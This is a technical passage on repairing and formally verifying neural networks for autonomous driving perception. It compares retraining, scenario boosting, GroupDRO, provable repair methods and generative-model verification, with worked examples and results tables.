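The first two columns of figures use different denominators. The paper's formula for corrections divides by all test images, but its results make sense only as a share of the original network's errors. For example, one method corrected more than 70 percent on the digits, where the original network was wrong on only 2.1 percent of images.

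A high correction rate can mean little improvement. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier, fixed 36.49 percent of earlier errors on one image collection but introduced new errors on 12.39 percent of all test images. The original network was wrong on about 34 percent of the test images, so the corrections amounted to about 12.6 percent of the test set, and the new errors nearly canceled them out. Another method, which made small random changes to neurons, introduced almost no new errors but corrected nothing on four of the five collections.

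Only 63 of the 80 combinations of method and collection produced usable results. In five others, the method reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent, and the rest failed to run or did not suit the network. The averages leave out these 17 cases, so they make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Of the 63, only 11 corrected more than 5 percent of earlier errors without reducing overall accuracy. Ten of those 11 used methods that change the whole network.

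Most methods did worse on larger networks. Apricot, which adjusts a network using 20 others trained on parts of the data, corrected more than 70 percent of the errors on digits but only 2.62 percent with an 18-layer residual network. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent. HUDD and two fine-tuning methods, including DeepRepair, did better on ImageNet.

Fixes also had less visible side effects. HUDD raised accuracy by about 5 percent on one collection, but it made networks easier to fool with adversarial images on all five collections. You et al. reduced side effects by combining the predictions of the old and repaired networks, but a car would have to run both.

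These results are discouraging for general-purpose repair, but the study did not directly test retraining on a scenario. It applied the methods to a mixture of errors from each collection, many of which may have been isolated cases that no shared fix could correct. It also tested image classifiers, not detectors that locate objects in a road scene.

Newer methods may do better. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, report a typical accuracy loss of less than 2 percent. They tested their method on planted weaknesses, adversarial images and unfair predictions, so its value for rare scenes is unknown.

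### Training on a well-chosen group

Retraining works much better when the examples share a tested weakness. Gao and colleagues took 30 groups of failures that people had found with AdaVision, such as a classifier mistaking lemons next to tea for soup. They fine-tuned a large classifier on 20 images from each group (600 in total) and tested it on 50 new images per group. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same classifier on 600 general images of the same kinds of object.

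| Test images | Accuracy before | After 600 general images | After 600 images from the failure groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Images of the same groups from a Google search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| 19 related control groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |

The classifier's error rate on new images from the groups fell from 27.4 to 8.8 percent, so it had learned more than the 600 training images. The Google results show that the improvement did not depend on the original image source. Gao and colleagues chose the control groups to detect new shortcuts. For the lemons, they checked that the classifier could still recognize the soup. Accuracy on the control groups did not fall.

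General images of the same objects produced more than half of the improvement in the first row, so part of the benefit came simply from adding suitable training data. Targeting the failures helped further, leaving about half as many errors as general images did.

The steady ImageNet accuracy doesn't rule out regressions, since equal numbers of gains and losses would leave it unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that smaller networks may forget more of what they learned earlier. Fixing a detector would take more work, because people would have to mark the location of each missed object as well as identify it.

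Detection research also supports choosing examples carefully. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) selects new training data by estimating how unusual each object is for the network. This improved detection of rare objects, such as vehicles with irregular shapes, by 30.97 percent. The method does not need a named scenario, but the rare objects it finds are not necessarily the ones the network misses.

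### Why boosting single failures breaks down

In AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, engineers train a series of simple models. After each round, the algorithm increases the weight of every example that the latest model got wrong, relative to the ones it got right, by a factor of

(1 − ε) / ε

where ε is the model's weighted error rate. If ε is 10 percent, the factor is 9. An example that three such models in a row get wrong then has 729 times the weight of one that they all get right.

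Feldman notes that AdaBoost can reach its best accuracy on many problems while fitting every training example. But if an example is mislabeled, good models' predictions keep failing to match the label, so AdaBoost keeps increasing the example's weight. If a pedestrian is wrongly marked on an empty road, a network can fit the label by memorizing that frame, which may cause false alarms on similar roads, or by becoming more willing to report pedestrians everywhere. Even a correct label can have this effect if a reflection has removed almost all evidence of the person from the image.

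Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this sensitivity to noise one of two fatal limitations of classical boosting for driving. The other is that boosting can only reweight examples already in the training set. If the set contains three fallen riders, giving them more weight makes the network fit those three more closely, but it doesn't add the variety that was needed in the toy example to generalize to a new rider.

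### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's alternative, scenario boosting, focuses on the scenario with the highest average loss instead of the single worst example. It frames this as a game in which Meteor searches for that scenario and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on it. Suppose the average loss is 0.6 on fallen riders and 0.3 on half-hidden pedestrians. Meteor supplies variations of fallen riders until their average loss drops below 0.3, then switches to the pedestrians.

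Averaging limits the influence of one mislabeled frame, but not of an error repeated throughout a scenario. If an automatic labeling program misses the fallen riders in every clip, a network that detects them correctly will have a high loss on the whole scenario. Scenario boosting would then train the network to stop detecting them. Engineers need to check a scenario's labels before they boost it.

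Mobileye has not published before-and-after failure rates for scenario boosting, so the best available evidence comes from a close relative called GroupDRO. GroupDRO also minimizes the loss on the worst group, but it uses a fixed list of groups and needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Bayat and colleagues compare it with ordinary training on two image collections and two text collections:

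| Collection | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, GroupDRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 97.3% | 90.2% | 72.6% | 86.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 95.6% | 93.1% | 47.2% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.4% | 80.6% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| Online comments | 83.1% | 84.2% | 69.5% | 73.8% |

Accuracy on the worst group improved in all four collections, by as much as 41 percentage points, but average accuracy fell in three. On the bird images, the worst group's error rate halved while the average error rate more than tripled. A carmaker could not accept such an increase in errors on ordinary pedestrians, so it would have to combine scenario boosting with a limit on how much accuracy can fall in other scenarios.

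The worst scenario may also be one that no network can solve. If a van completely hides a pedestrian, a single camera frame contains no evidence of the person, and the loss stays high however long training continues. Unless engineers set such scenarios aside, Meteor keeps selecting them instead of scenarios that expose weaknesses training could correct.

Scenario boosting can also lead to memorization if Meteor supplies the same clips every time. A large network can fit all of them, which lowers the scenario's average loss to almost zero. Meteor then moves on even though the network still misses new fallen riders. To prevent this, Meteor has to measure the loss in each round on new variations, with roads, riders and camera positions that the network has not trained on.

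## Repairing a network with a mathematical proof

Retraining lowers an average loss, so it can stop while the network still misses some of the clips that engineers added. Provable repair rules this out. Engineers specify a set of inputs and what the network must output for them, and an algorithm computes new parameters that are mathematically guaranteed to produce those outputs.

### The repair problem and its four aims

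Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, define the provable repair problem: given a network N and a repair specification, find a network N′ that satisfies the specification. The specification lists inputs x and gives each one a set of linear inequalities that the output must meet:

A_x · N′(x) ≤ b_x

The matrix A_x and the vector b_x encode the requirement, which for a classifier is that the correct class scores higher than every other class.

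Sotoudeh and Thakur set four aims for a repair method:

- **Efficacy:** N′ is right on every input in the specification.
- **Generalization:** N′ is also right on similar inputs.
- **Locality:** N′ behaves as N did on dissimilar inputs.
- **Efficiency:** the algorithm is fast enough for real networks.

Generalization is measured by the rise in accuracy on similar inputs outside the specification, and locality by drawdown, the fall in accuracy on dissimilar inputs. Like any comparison of overall accuracy, drawdown can hide regressions.

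### Why changing one weight has two effects

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For positive x, the small example network that Sotoudeh and Thakur use computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Below x = 1 the second unit is off, and the output is −x. Above 1 both units are on, and the output stays at −1. The network therefore gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5.

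Suppose engineers raise the weight on x in the second unit from 1 to w. At x = 0.75, the unit's input is 0.75w − 1, which is negative until w reaches 4/3, so the output stays at −0.75 up to that point. Beyond it the output rises, reaching −0.25 at w = 2. Raising the weight to 2 makes the unit respond more strongly, but it also moves the point where the unit switches on from x = 1 to x = 0.5.

In a deep network, each unit that switches also changes the inputs to later units, so an exact method may have to consider a huge number of on-off combinations. Repairing even one layer this way is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method could repair a small aircraft network on only three inputs after running for a few days.

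### Decoupled networks

The repair method uses two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The value channel computes the output, but each of its units takes its on-off state from the matching unit in the activation channel. The two channels start with identical weights, so they initially compute exactly what the original network did.

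The algorithm then changes weights only in the value channel. At x = 0.75, the second unit is off in the activation channel, so it contributes nothing no matter how its value weight changes. At x = 1.5, the unit is on, so it passes on its value even if that value becomes negative.

With the on-off states fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights of any single value layer:

N′(x) = N(x) + J_x · Δ

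Δ is the list of weight changes, and J_x gives the effect of each one on the output at x. The equation is exact for changes of any size, but it would fail if the algorithm changed two layers at once, because the changes would multiply each other. For smooth activation functions, the value channel replaces the on-off state with the function's tangent line at the activation channel's value. This lets the method also repair listed inputs in networks without ReLUs.

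### A worked repair

Suppose the example network's output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let Δ₂ be the change in the first unit's weight on x, Δ₃ the change in the second unit's weight, and Δ₄ the change in the constant added to the second unit's input. (Δ₁ belongs to a unit that is off for positive x.) The repaired outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

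N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Finding the smallest changes that meet both requirements is a linear program, a problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. In this case it can be solved by hand:

1. The requirement at 0.5 holds if Δ₂ is between 0.6 and 1.
2. Raising Δ₂ also lowers the output at 1.5, which is already too low. The best choice is therefore 0.6, which brings that output down to −1.9.
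3. The output at 1.5 now has to rise by at least 1.7. One unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5, and one unit of Δ₄ raises it by only 1. The cheapest solution is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0.

The repaired network gives −0.8 at 0.5 and −0.2 at 1.5, so it meets both requirements. For a real network, a solver does the same with one unknown for each weight in the layer.

### What is proved and what is only measured

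A solution to the linear program guarantees that the outputs on the listed inputs are correct and that no smaller change to that value layer would make them correct. If the program has no solution, this proves that no change to that layer of the decoupled network can satisfy the specification. Fine-tuning provides no such proof, so when it fails, engineers don't know whether a different learning rate would have worked.

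No theorem covers the inputs that engineers left out. In the example, the output at x = 2 moves from −1 to about 0.07, although the engineers didn't request a change there. The repair also creates a jump at x = 1. The original network gave almost the same output on either side of that point, but the repaired one gives −1.6 just below it and −0.47 just above. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, criticize decoupled networks for such jumps. They also point out that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior, so minimizing the weight change does not guarantee locality.

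Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) show in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that efficacy alone is easy to guarantee, using a lookup table that stores the listed images and returns the right answer for each. The table is provably correct on the specification and has no drawdown, but it has no generalization either, so it would be useless on the road. To tell whether a provable repair is better than the table, engineers have to measure the repaired network's results on unlisted inputs.

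### From single inputs to lines and planes

Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the guarantee to infinitely many inputs by using the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The input space divides into linear regions, and within each region the same units are on, so the output is a linear function of the input. Changing the value channel does not move the boundaries of these regions. So if the outputs satisfy a set of linear inequalities at the corners of a region, they satisfy them throughout the region.

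For example, suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. This interval spans two linear regions, which meet at x = 1. The algorithm checks both ends of each piece, so it checks x = 1 twice, in case the repaired network jumps there. The requirement at 0.5 needs Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the requirement just below 1 needs it to be at most −0.2. With Δ₂ = −0.2 and no other changes, the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which proves the requirement for the whole interval.

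The same method can cover a range of image conditions. If I is a clear image and I_f is the same image in fog, then the blends

(1 − t) · I + t · I_f, with t from 0 to 1

form a line of images with gradually thicker fog. Checking the corners along that line proves that the network classifies all of them correctly.

The difficulty is the number of regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur expect to grow roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units and an n-dimensional set of inputs. Their tools could handle lines in large networks and planes in medium-sized ones.

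### The 2021 experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on three tasks and compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusted all parameters until the network was right on every repair input. Cautious fine-tuning adjusted one layer, penalized large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair inputs.

**Natural adversarial images** are unaltered photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong, such as one of a fox squirrel that the test network classified as a sea lion with 99 percent confidence. The network had 727,626 parameters and correctly classified 93.6 percent of ordinary photographs from nine classes, but only 18.6 percent of 752 adversarial ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on 100, 200, 400 and then all 752 of these images.

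Provable repair corrected every repair image, with a drawdown of 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Full fine-tuning also corrected them all, but its drawdown was 8.2 to 15.4 points. On all 752 images, full fine-tuning took between 82 and 153 minutes, compared with about 8 minutes for provable repair. Cautious fine-tuning had no drawdown, but it never got more than 28 percent of the repair images right. With all 752 images, the solver found repairs for seven of the ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

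The drawdown figures somewhat favor provable repair, because they are for whichever layer had the lowest drawdown, and the same 500 or so test photographs were used to choose the layer and to report its drawdown. The experiment also doesn't measure generalization, because the images share no feature that would let a repair extend to other images.

**Fogged digits.** The second network, with 88,010 parameters, read clear handwritten digits with 96.5 percent accuracy but foggy ones with only 19.5 percent. Each repair input was a line from a clear digit to its foggy version. Fine-tuning can't use infinitely many images, so it received random samples from the lines. The table gives the gain in accuracy on foggy digits, followed by the drawdown on clear ones, both in percentage points:

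| Lines repaired | Provable repair, layer 2 | Provable repair, layer 3 | Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 27.5 / 8.3 | 4.2 / 56.0 |
| 25 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 | 22.4 / 36.5 |
| 50 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | 55.8 / 4.7 | Failed |
| 100 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 60.0 / 3.2 | 37.7 / 31.4 |

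Provable repair did better with ten lines and needed no tuning, but from 25 lines upward, fine-tuning with the lower learning rate generalized much better. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's advantage as slight, although with 100 lines it scored 14 points higher than the better provable repair and had less drawdown. Engineers who can try several learning rates and test each result would probably prefer fine-tuning here, unless they need certainty about every blend on the lines.

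**Aircraft collision avoidance.** The third network, from the ACAS Xu system, has 13,350 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs one of five steering advisories. Earlier work had shown that it violates a safety property that allows only two of the advisories in certain situations.

A linear program can't express "either of these two outputs," so at each corner Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever one the original network had scored higher. They applied this requirement to ten planes through the five-dimensional input space. Only the last layer had a solution, which the algorithm found in 21 seconds.

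They then tested 5,466 other inputs on which the original network violated the property, and another 5,466 on which it did not:

| | Violations corrected | Correct inputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair | 5,176 (94.7%) | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,250 (96.0%) | 650 (11.9%) |
| Cautious fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 5,466 (100%) | Under 1% |

This zero drawdown is stronger evidence than usual. The network got every input in that group right before the repair, so gains on some inputs could not have offset new errors on others.

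Cautious fine-tuning matched or nearly matched provable repair on both measures, but it lacked the guarantee. The networks it produced still got between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair inputs wrong, compared with 3 for the original network. That difference in efficacy could matter a great deal for an aircraft, but the three experiments do not show that provable repairs generalize better than well-tuned training.

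### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network has to run both channels. In tests by Tao and colleagues, this took 0.35 seconds for 10,000 digits, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original network. Their own method changes the original network's parameters but keeps its structure, so existing verification tools can still check it.

To keep the problem linear, the repair method adds inequalities that hold each unit in a chosen on-off state at each listed input. In the paper's example, a small network outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, and both outputs must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Only one hidden unit is on at these inputs. Its weight is −1, and the network multiplies its output by 0.5 and then adds a constant of −0.5. The inequalities keep that unit on and the others off, and the solver changes the weight to −0.4 and the constant to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1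 and −0.1.

The extra inequalities rule out any repair that would need a unit to switch on or off at a listed input. The solver can therefore fail even when a repair exists. If it fails, engineers can choose different on-off states and try again.

Tao and colleagues repaired three digit-recognition networks using 100 foggy images for each. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose by 19 to 32 points, compared with 7 to 23 points for repairs using decoupled networks, and drawdown was lower for all three. The best repaired network still misclassified about half of the other foggy digits.

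They also repaired two much larger classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, using 50 foggy photographs each. The repairs took between half an hour and an hour. The decoupled method ran out of memory on both networks. Accuracy on the generalization set rose by 19 and 23 points, with a drawdown of at most 1.3 points. But that set contained the same 50 photographs with thinner or thicker fog, so the result is weak evidence of how well the repairs would work on new scenes.

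Drawdown also depends on the activation function. When Tao and colleagues repaired digit networks on 100 images, drawdown was 25 points with an activation function called Hardswish and 42 points with one called GELU. Both repairs were provably correct on all 100 images but badly damaged the networks. GELU is common in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents a method designed for transformers that classify images. It also keeps the architecture and guarantees the right class for every listed image.

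### Local patches

Fu and Li's method finds the linear region that contains a wrong input and adds a small patch network that is active almost only there. They prove that the repair leaves outputs unchanged away from that region.

Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the output must lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the network gives 2.6. In the region containing that point, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. A linear program finds the smallest correction that brings the whole region within the limits:

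p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂

The output at (0.9, 0.9) falls to 1.7, and the highest output in the region falls from 3 to 2. A second small network, the support network, outputs 1 inside the region and drops quickly to 0 outside it. Combining the two networks confines the correction to the region and a thin border around it, and avoids the jumps of a decoupled network.

Guaranteeing that a patch stays local limits how well it generalizes. Fu and Li note that a patch also corrects every other input in its region that the network gets wrong, but these regions can be tiny. When Tao and colleagues patched digit networks on 100 foggy images, accuracy on 9,000 other foggy images did not improve, so by that measure the patches did no better than the lookup table.

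Patches also make the network larger. Each patch adds about 165,000 parameters to one digit-recognition network that starts with about 90,000. Another digit-recognition network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million after 500 patches, and then took a minute to process one image.

Tao and colleagues also dispute the guarantee of correctness. They report that if two listed inputs lie in the same region and have conflicting requirements, the patching tool returns a wrong network instead of reporting the conflict. They were promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the specific cases they give. No independent comparison settles the dispute, because the 16 fixing methods that You and colleagues compared include local patches but not the decoupled method or its 2023 successor.

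Patches that correct only one input can also be used to make a network forget chosen training examples. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by patching the network to give wrong answers on those examples.

### Covering larger regions

Lines and planes are thin slices of the input space. Tao and colleagues can cover regions with more dimensions because they don't count the linear regions inside them. They change the parameters so that each unit in the earlier layers stays in one state across the whole region. This makes the network linear there, so the solver has to check only the region's corners.

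Tao and colleagues used this method to repair the aircraft network on 24 five-dimensional boxes in under a minute. The repair corrected all 169,625 violations they tested outside the boxes, but it made the network wrong on 0.6 percent of the inputs it had previously handled correctly. They then divided the entire valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired all of them in 102 seconds. The resulting network provably satisfies all five of its safety properties on every valid input, so the repair does not need to generalize further for those properties. The network could still give poor advice while satisfying them, and Tao and colleagues do not report how many previously correct outputs this second repair made wrong.

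Images are harder because they have so many dimensions. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can become slightly lighter or darker, the possible images form a cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Tao and colleagues got as far as 16 pixels, or 65,536 corners, which took about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

A cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners has only 1,568 sides, so describing it by its sides takes far less computation. Tao and Thakur (2024) describe regions this way in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region as functions of the new parameters, then choose parameters for which the bounds meet the requirement. They tested the method on classifiers for two collections of small color photographs, with 3,072 and 12,288 numbers per image, and on language models that classify the sentiment of a text.

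The calculated bounds on a network's output can be wider than the range it can actually produce. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two hidden units that can each reach 14, but never for the same input. A simple bound that treats the units as independent allows the output to fall to −1.8, although it can't go below −0.6. A repair based on that bound would change the network more than necessary, or fail when a repair exists. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by tracking how the units depend on the inputs.

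Ma and colleagues aim to stop a classifier from treating people differently because of attributes such as sex or age. Gradient descent first narrows the bounds in the earlier layers, and a solver then repairs the last layer so that everyone similar to a listed person provably gets the same result. They report that fairness also improved by about 96 percent across the full datasets, compared with 71 percent for the best method without a guarantee. This improvement was measured, not proved, but it is better evidence of generalization than exists for most provable methods.

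The networks and input sets differ widely between methods:

| Method | Networks repaired | Inputs covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 727,626 parameters for single images, 88,010 for lines, 13,350 for planes | Listed inputs, lines and planes |
| Fu and Li | Up to about 440,000 parameters, in tests by Tao and colleagues | Linear regions around listed inputs |
| Tao and colleagues | 143.7 million parameters for single images, about 150,000 for regions | Listed inputs, and regions with up to tens of thousands of corners |
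| Nawas and colleagues | Vision transformers | Listed images |
| Tao and Thakur | Image classifiers and sentiment classifiers | Regions around listed inputs |
| Ma and colleagues | Two-class classifiers of personal records | Everyone similar to a listed person |

The image networks in these experiments are all classifiers. A repair specification for a car's detector would involve more outputs and many more input dimensions.

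*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extends provable repair from a network's outputs to its gradients, which describe how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The method changes the network so that its gradients provably meet a requirement. Tao and Thakur applied it to image classifiers and to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In principle, engineers could use this method to limit the influence of a wrong cue, such as the test track behind a fallen rider.

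### How hard repair is to compute

These methods are fast because they solve restricted versions of the problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) analyzes a more general version, deciding whether engineers can change at most k parameters, within given limits, so that the output is acceptable for every input in a region.

The problem's complexity class depends on which values the parameters can take. If they must come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible challenge. Here, the choice is the parameters and the challenges are the inputs. If the parameters can be any real numbers within the limits, Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, which has the same form but allows polynomial equations over the real numbers. The polynomials arise because unknown weights multiply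 unknown values from earlier layers. Decoupled networks avoid these products by changing only one layer and fixing the on-off states.

Both results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is as hard as any problem in the two classes. The case where k is zero gives a lower limit. Engineers then can't change anything, so the question is whether the existing network is already correct on the whole region. For ReLU networks that question is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every network and region is very unlikely to exist.

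This is consistent with the fast running times above. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm runs in polynomial time in the number of corners, but that number can grow exponentially with the region's number of dimensions.

Wurm also warns that rounding may undo a repair. Repair tools usually search over continuous values and then round the result to numbers the hardware can store. In the worked example, the exact value of Δ₃ is 17/15. Rounding it to 1.133 gives an output of −0.2005 at x = 1.5, just below the required −0.2. Smallest-change repairs are especially vulnerable because they often stop exactly at the edge of the requirement. Engineers can add a margin, for example by requiring at least −0.19, but they still need to verify the rounded network, since that is the one the car will run.

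## When a proof covers the failure in the world

A provable repair establishes that a network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a set X. Engineers want a different conclusion, which is that the car will not fail this way again. It follows only if five premises hold:

1. Engineers can write X down in a form that a solver can use.
2. Real instances of the scenario fall inside X.
3. The car runs the network that the proof covers.
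4. Later retraining preserves the proved property.
5. The rest of the car's software acts on the correct output in time.

Suppose all of them hold except that X leaves out some real scenes. The proof then still limits the scenario failure rate:

r(s) ≤ P(x is outside X), with x drawn from real instances of the scenario s

If X contains 90 percent of real foggy scenes, the network fails in at most 10 percent of foggy scenes. If X is a list of recorded images, practically every future scene is outside it, so the limit is 100 percent and the proof guarantees nothing about failures on the road.

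### Describing a scene in pixels

Fog is the easiest scenario to write down, because engineers can describe its effect on an image with a formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur's blends of a clear and a foggy image form a straight line in the space of images. Real fog departs from that line because it weakens light exponentially with distance, so distant objects fade faster than near ones. Suppose that in the foggy image a pedestrian 20 meters away keeps 37 percent of their contrast and a wall 60 meters away keeps 5 percent. In the blend halfway along the line, the pedestrian has 68 percent and the wall 52 percent. Real fog that left the pedestrian with 68 percent would leave the wall with only 32 percent, so the real image lies outside X. Engineers could follow the true curve with many short lines and a margin around them, but each curve starts from one clear image, so fog on another road follows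 a different curve.

Nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a fallen motorcyclist. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) notes that even the set of valid photographs is hard to define, since many arrays of pixel values don't correspond to any real scene. A common shortcut is to take a recorded image and use the set of images that differ from it only by slightly lighter or darker pixels. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that such sets miss the structure of real changes. If a rider in a dark jacket lies one pixel further to the left, pixels along the jacket's edge switch from dark to pale. A set that allows 2 percent changes in brightness therefore excludes that image, but includes countless noise patterns that no camera will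 record.

Engineers have even less information about a non-reproducible miss. When a reflection hides a pedestrian's outline in a single frame, that frame is the only failing input they can specify. They can prove that a repair fixes it, but the camera will almost certainly never record the same frame again. They can also enlarge X to include small changes in brightness, but the network already handles nearly all such scenes, so the larger proof adds little. The provable repair therefore has almost no benefit on the road and carries some risk of regressions.

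### The network in the car

A proof applies to exact parameters and exact inputs. Wurm warns that rounding the parameters can undo a repair. Changes outside the network can matter too. If an update makes the camera sharpen its images differently, the same foggy street produces different pixels, which may fall outside X.

Retraining changes the parameters, so the old proof no longer applies. The work needed to restore the guarantee depends on X. If X is a list of recorded images, engineers only have to run the new network on each one. Keeping a one-off frame on that list takes little work, but it also gives very little protection. If X is the set of lines between clear and foggy images, they have to find the network's linear regions again, because retraining moves the boundaries. If X describes whole scenes, a new verification can take hundreds of hours of computing. A company that retrains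 every week may then have to choose between its latest network and an older one that has a proof, unless it can repeat the repair and the proof each time.

### From a correct output to a stopped car

A self-driving car can crash even if its perception network's output is correct on every frame. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the investigators' finding that the system kept reclassifying the pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. A proof that the network reports some object in each frame would not have covered the software that determined how the car responded to those reports.

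The output also has to come early enough. A car traveling at 15 m/s that first detects an obstacle 10 meters ahead would have to brake at 11.25 m/s² to avoid it, which is more than ordinary brakes can deliver. A network could satisfy its specification in fog and still detect the obstacle too late for the car to stop. To rule this out, engineers have to include the distance to the object in the specification.

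The model of automated driving in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes other paths to an accident. The driving software can respond badly to a hazard that the perception system has detected. Some hazards, such as another car cutting in very closely, can cause a crash even when both parts work correctly.

### Proofs over a model of the camera

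Several research groups avoid the problem of pixels by describing the scene. They build a generator, a program that turns a few physical quantities into the image a camera would record, and connect it to the network they want to verify. X is then a range of positions and conditions, which engineers can easily write down.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network receives images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The generator produces such an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading error, and two latent variables that account for other differences, such as where the painted dashes appear. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of possible steering commands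 in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway unless it starts near the edge and points away from the center, and that it settles near the center within 16 seconds if its initial heading error is below 10 degrees.

Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-meter stretch of runway. To check the fit, they calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. That distance is almost never zero, so the results don't cover almost all of the training images. A proof that included them would also have to cover every image within some distance of a generated one, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work.

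An image generator that misses part of the scene can make a proof easier to obtain. One trial version of a runway image generator seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the painted dashes. A verifier would have had fewer kinds of image to check, and its proof would have been valid but left out much of the runway.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use physical quantities, such as lighting, as the latent variables. X then corresponds to a stated range of conditions. They verified a simulated car that has to stop short of a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times per second. They divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells:

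| Images and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Only the color test used the generator with physical quantities; the grayscale tests used an older one. A cell counts as failing if any starting point in it leads to a failure, and some of those starting points may leave too little room to stop at all. Akinwande and colleagues had so far analyzed only three of the undecided color cells.

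The new method decides far more cells than the earlier one, at least for tiny images, but the proof still doesn't apply to a real car. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) had criticized earlier camera and lidar models for not accounting for the difference between the model and real data.

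For the main color test, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original benchmark's network with a simpler one. The original network uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, which is hard to verify. In a separate comparison with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 meters compared with 0.17 meters for the larger one. Engineers might therefore have to give up some accuracy to get a proof.

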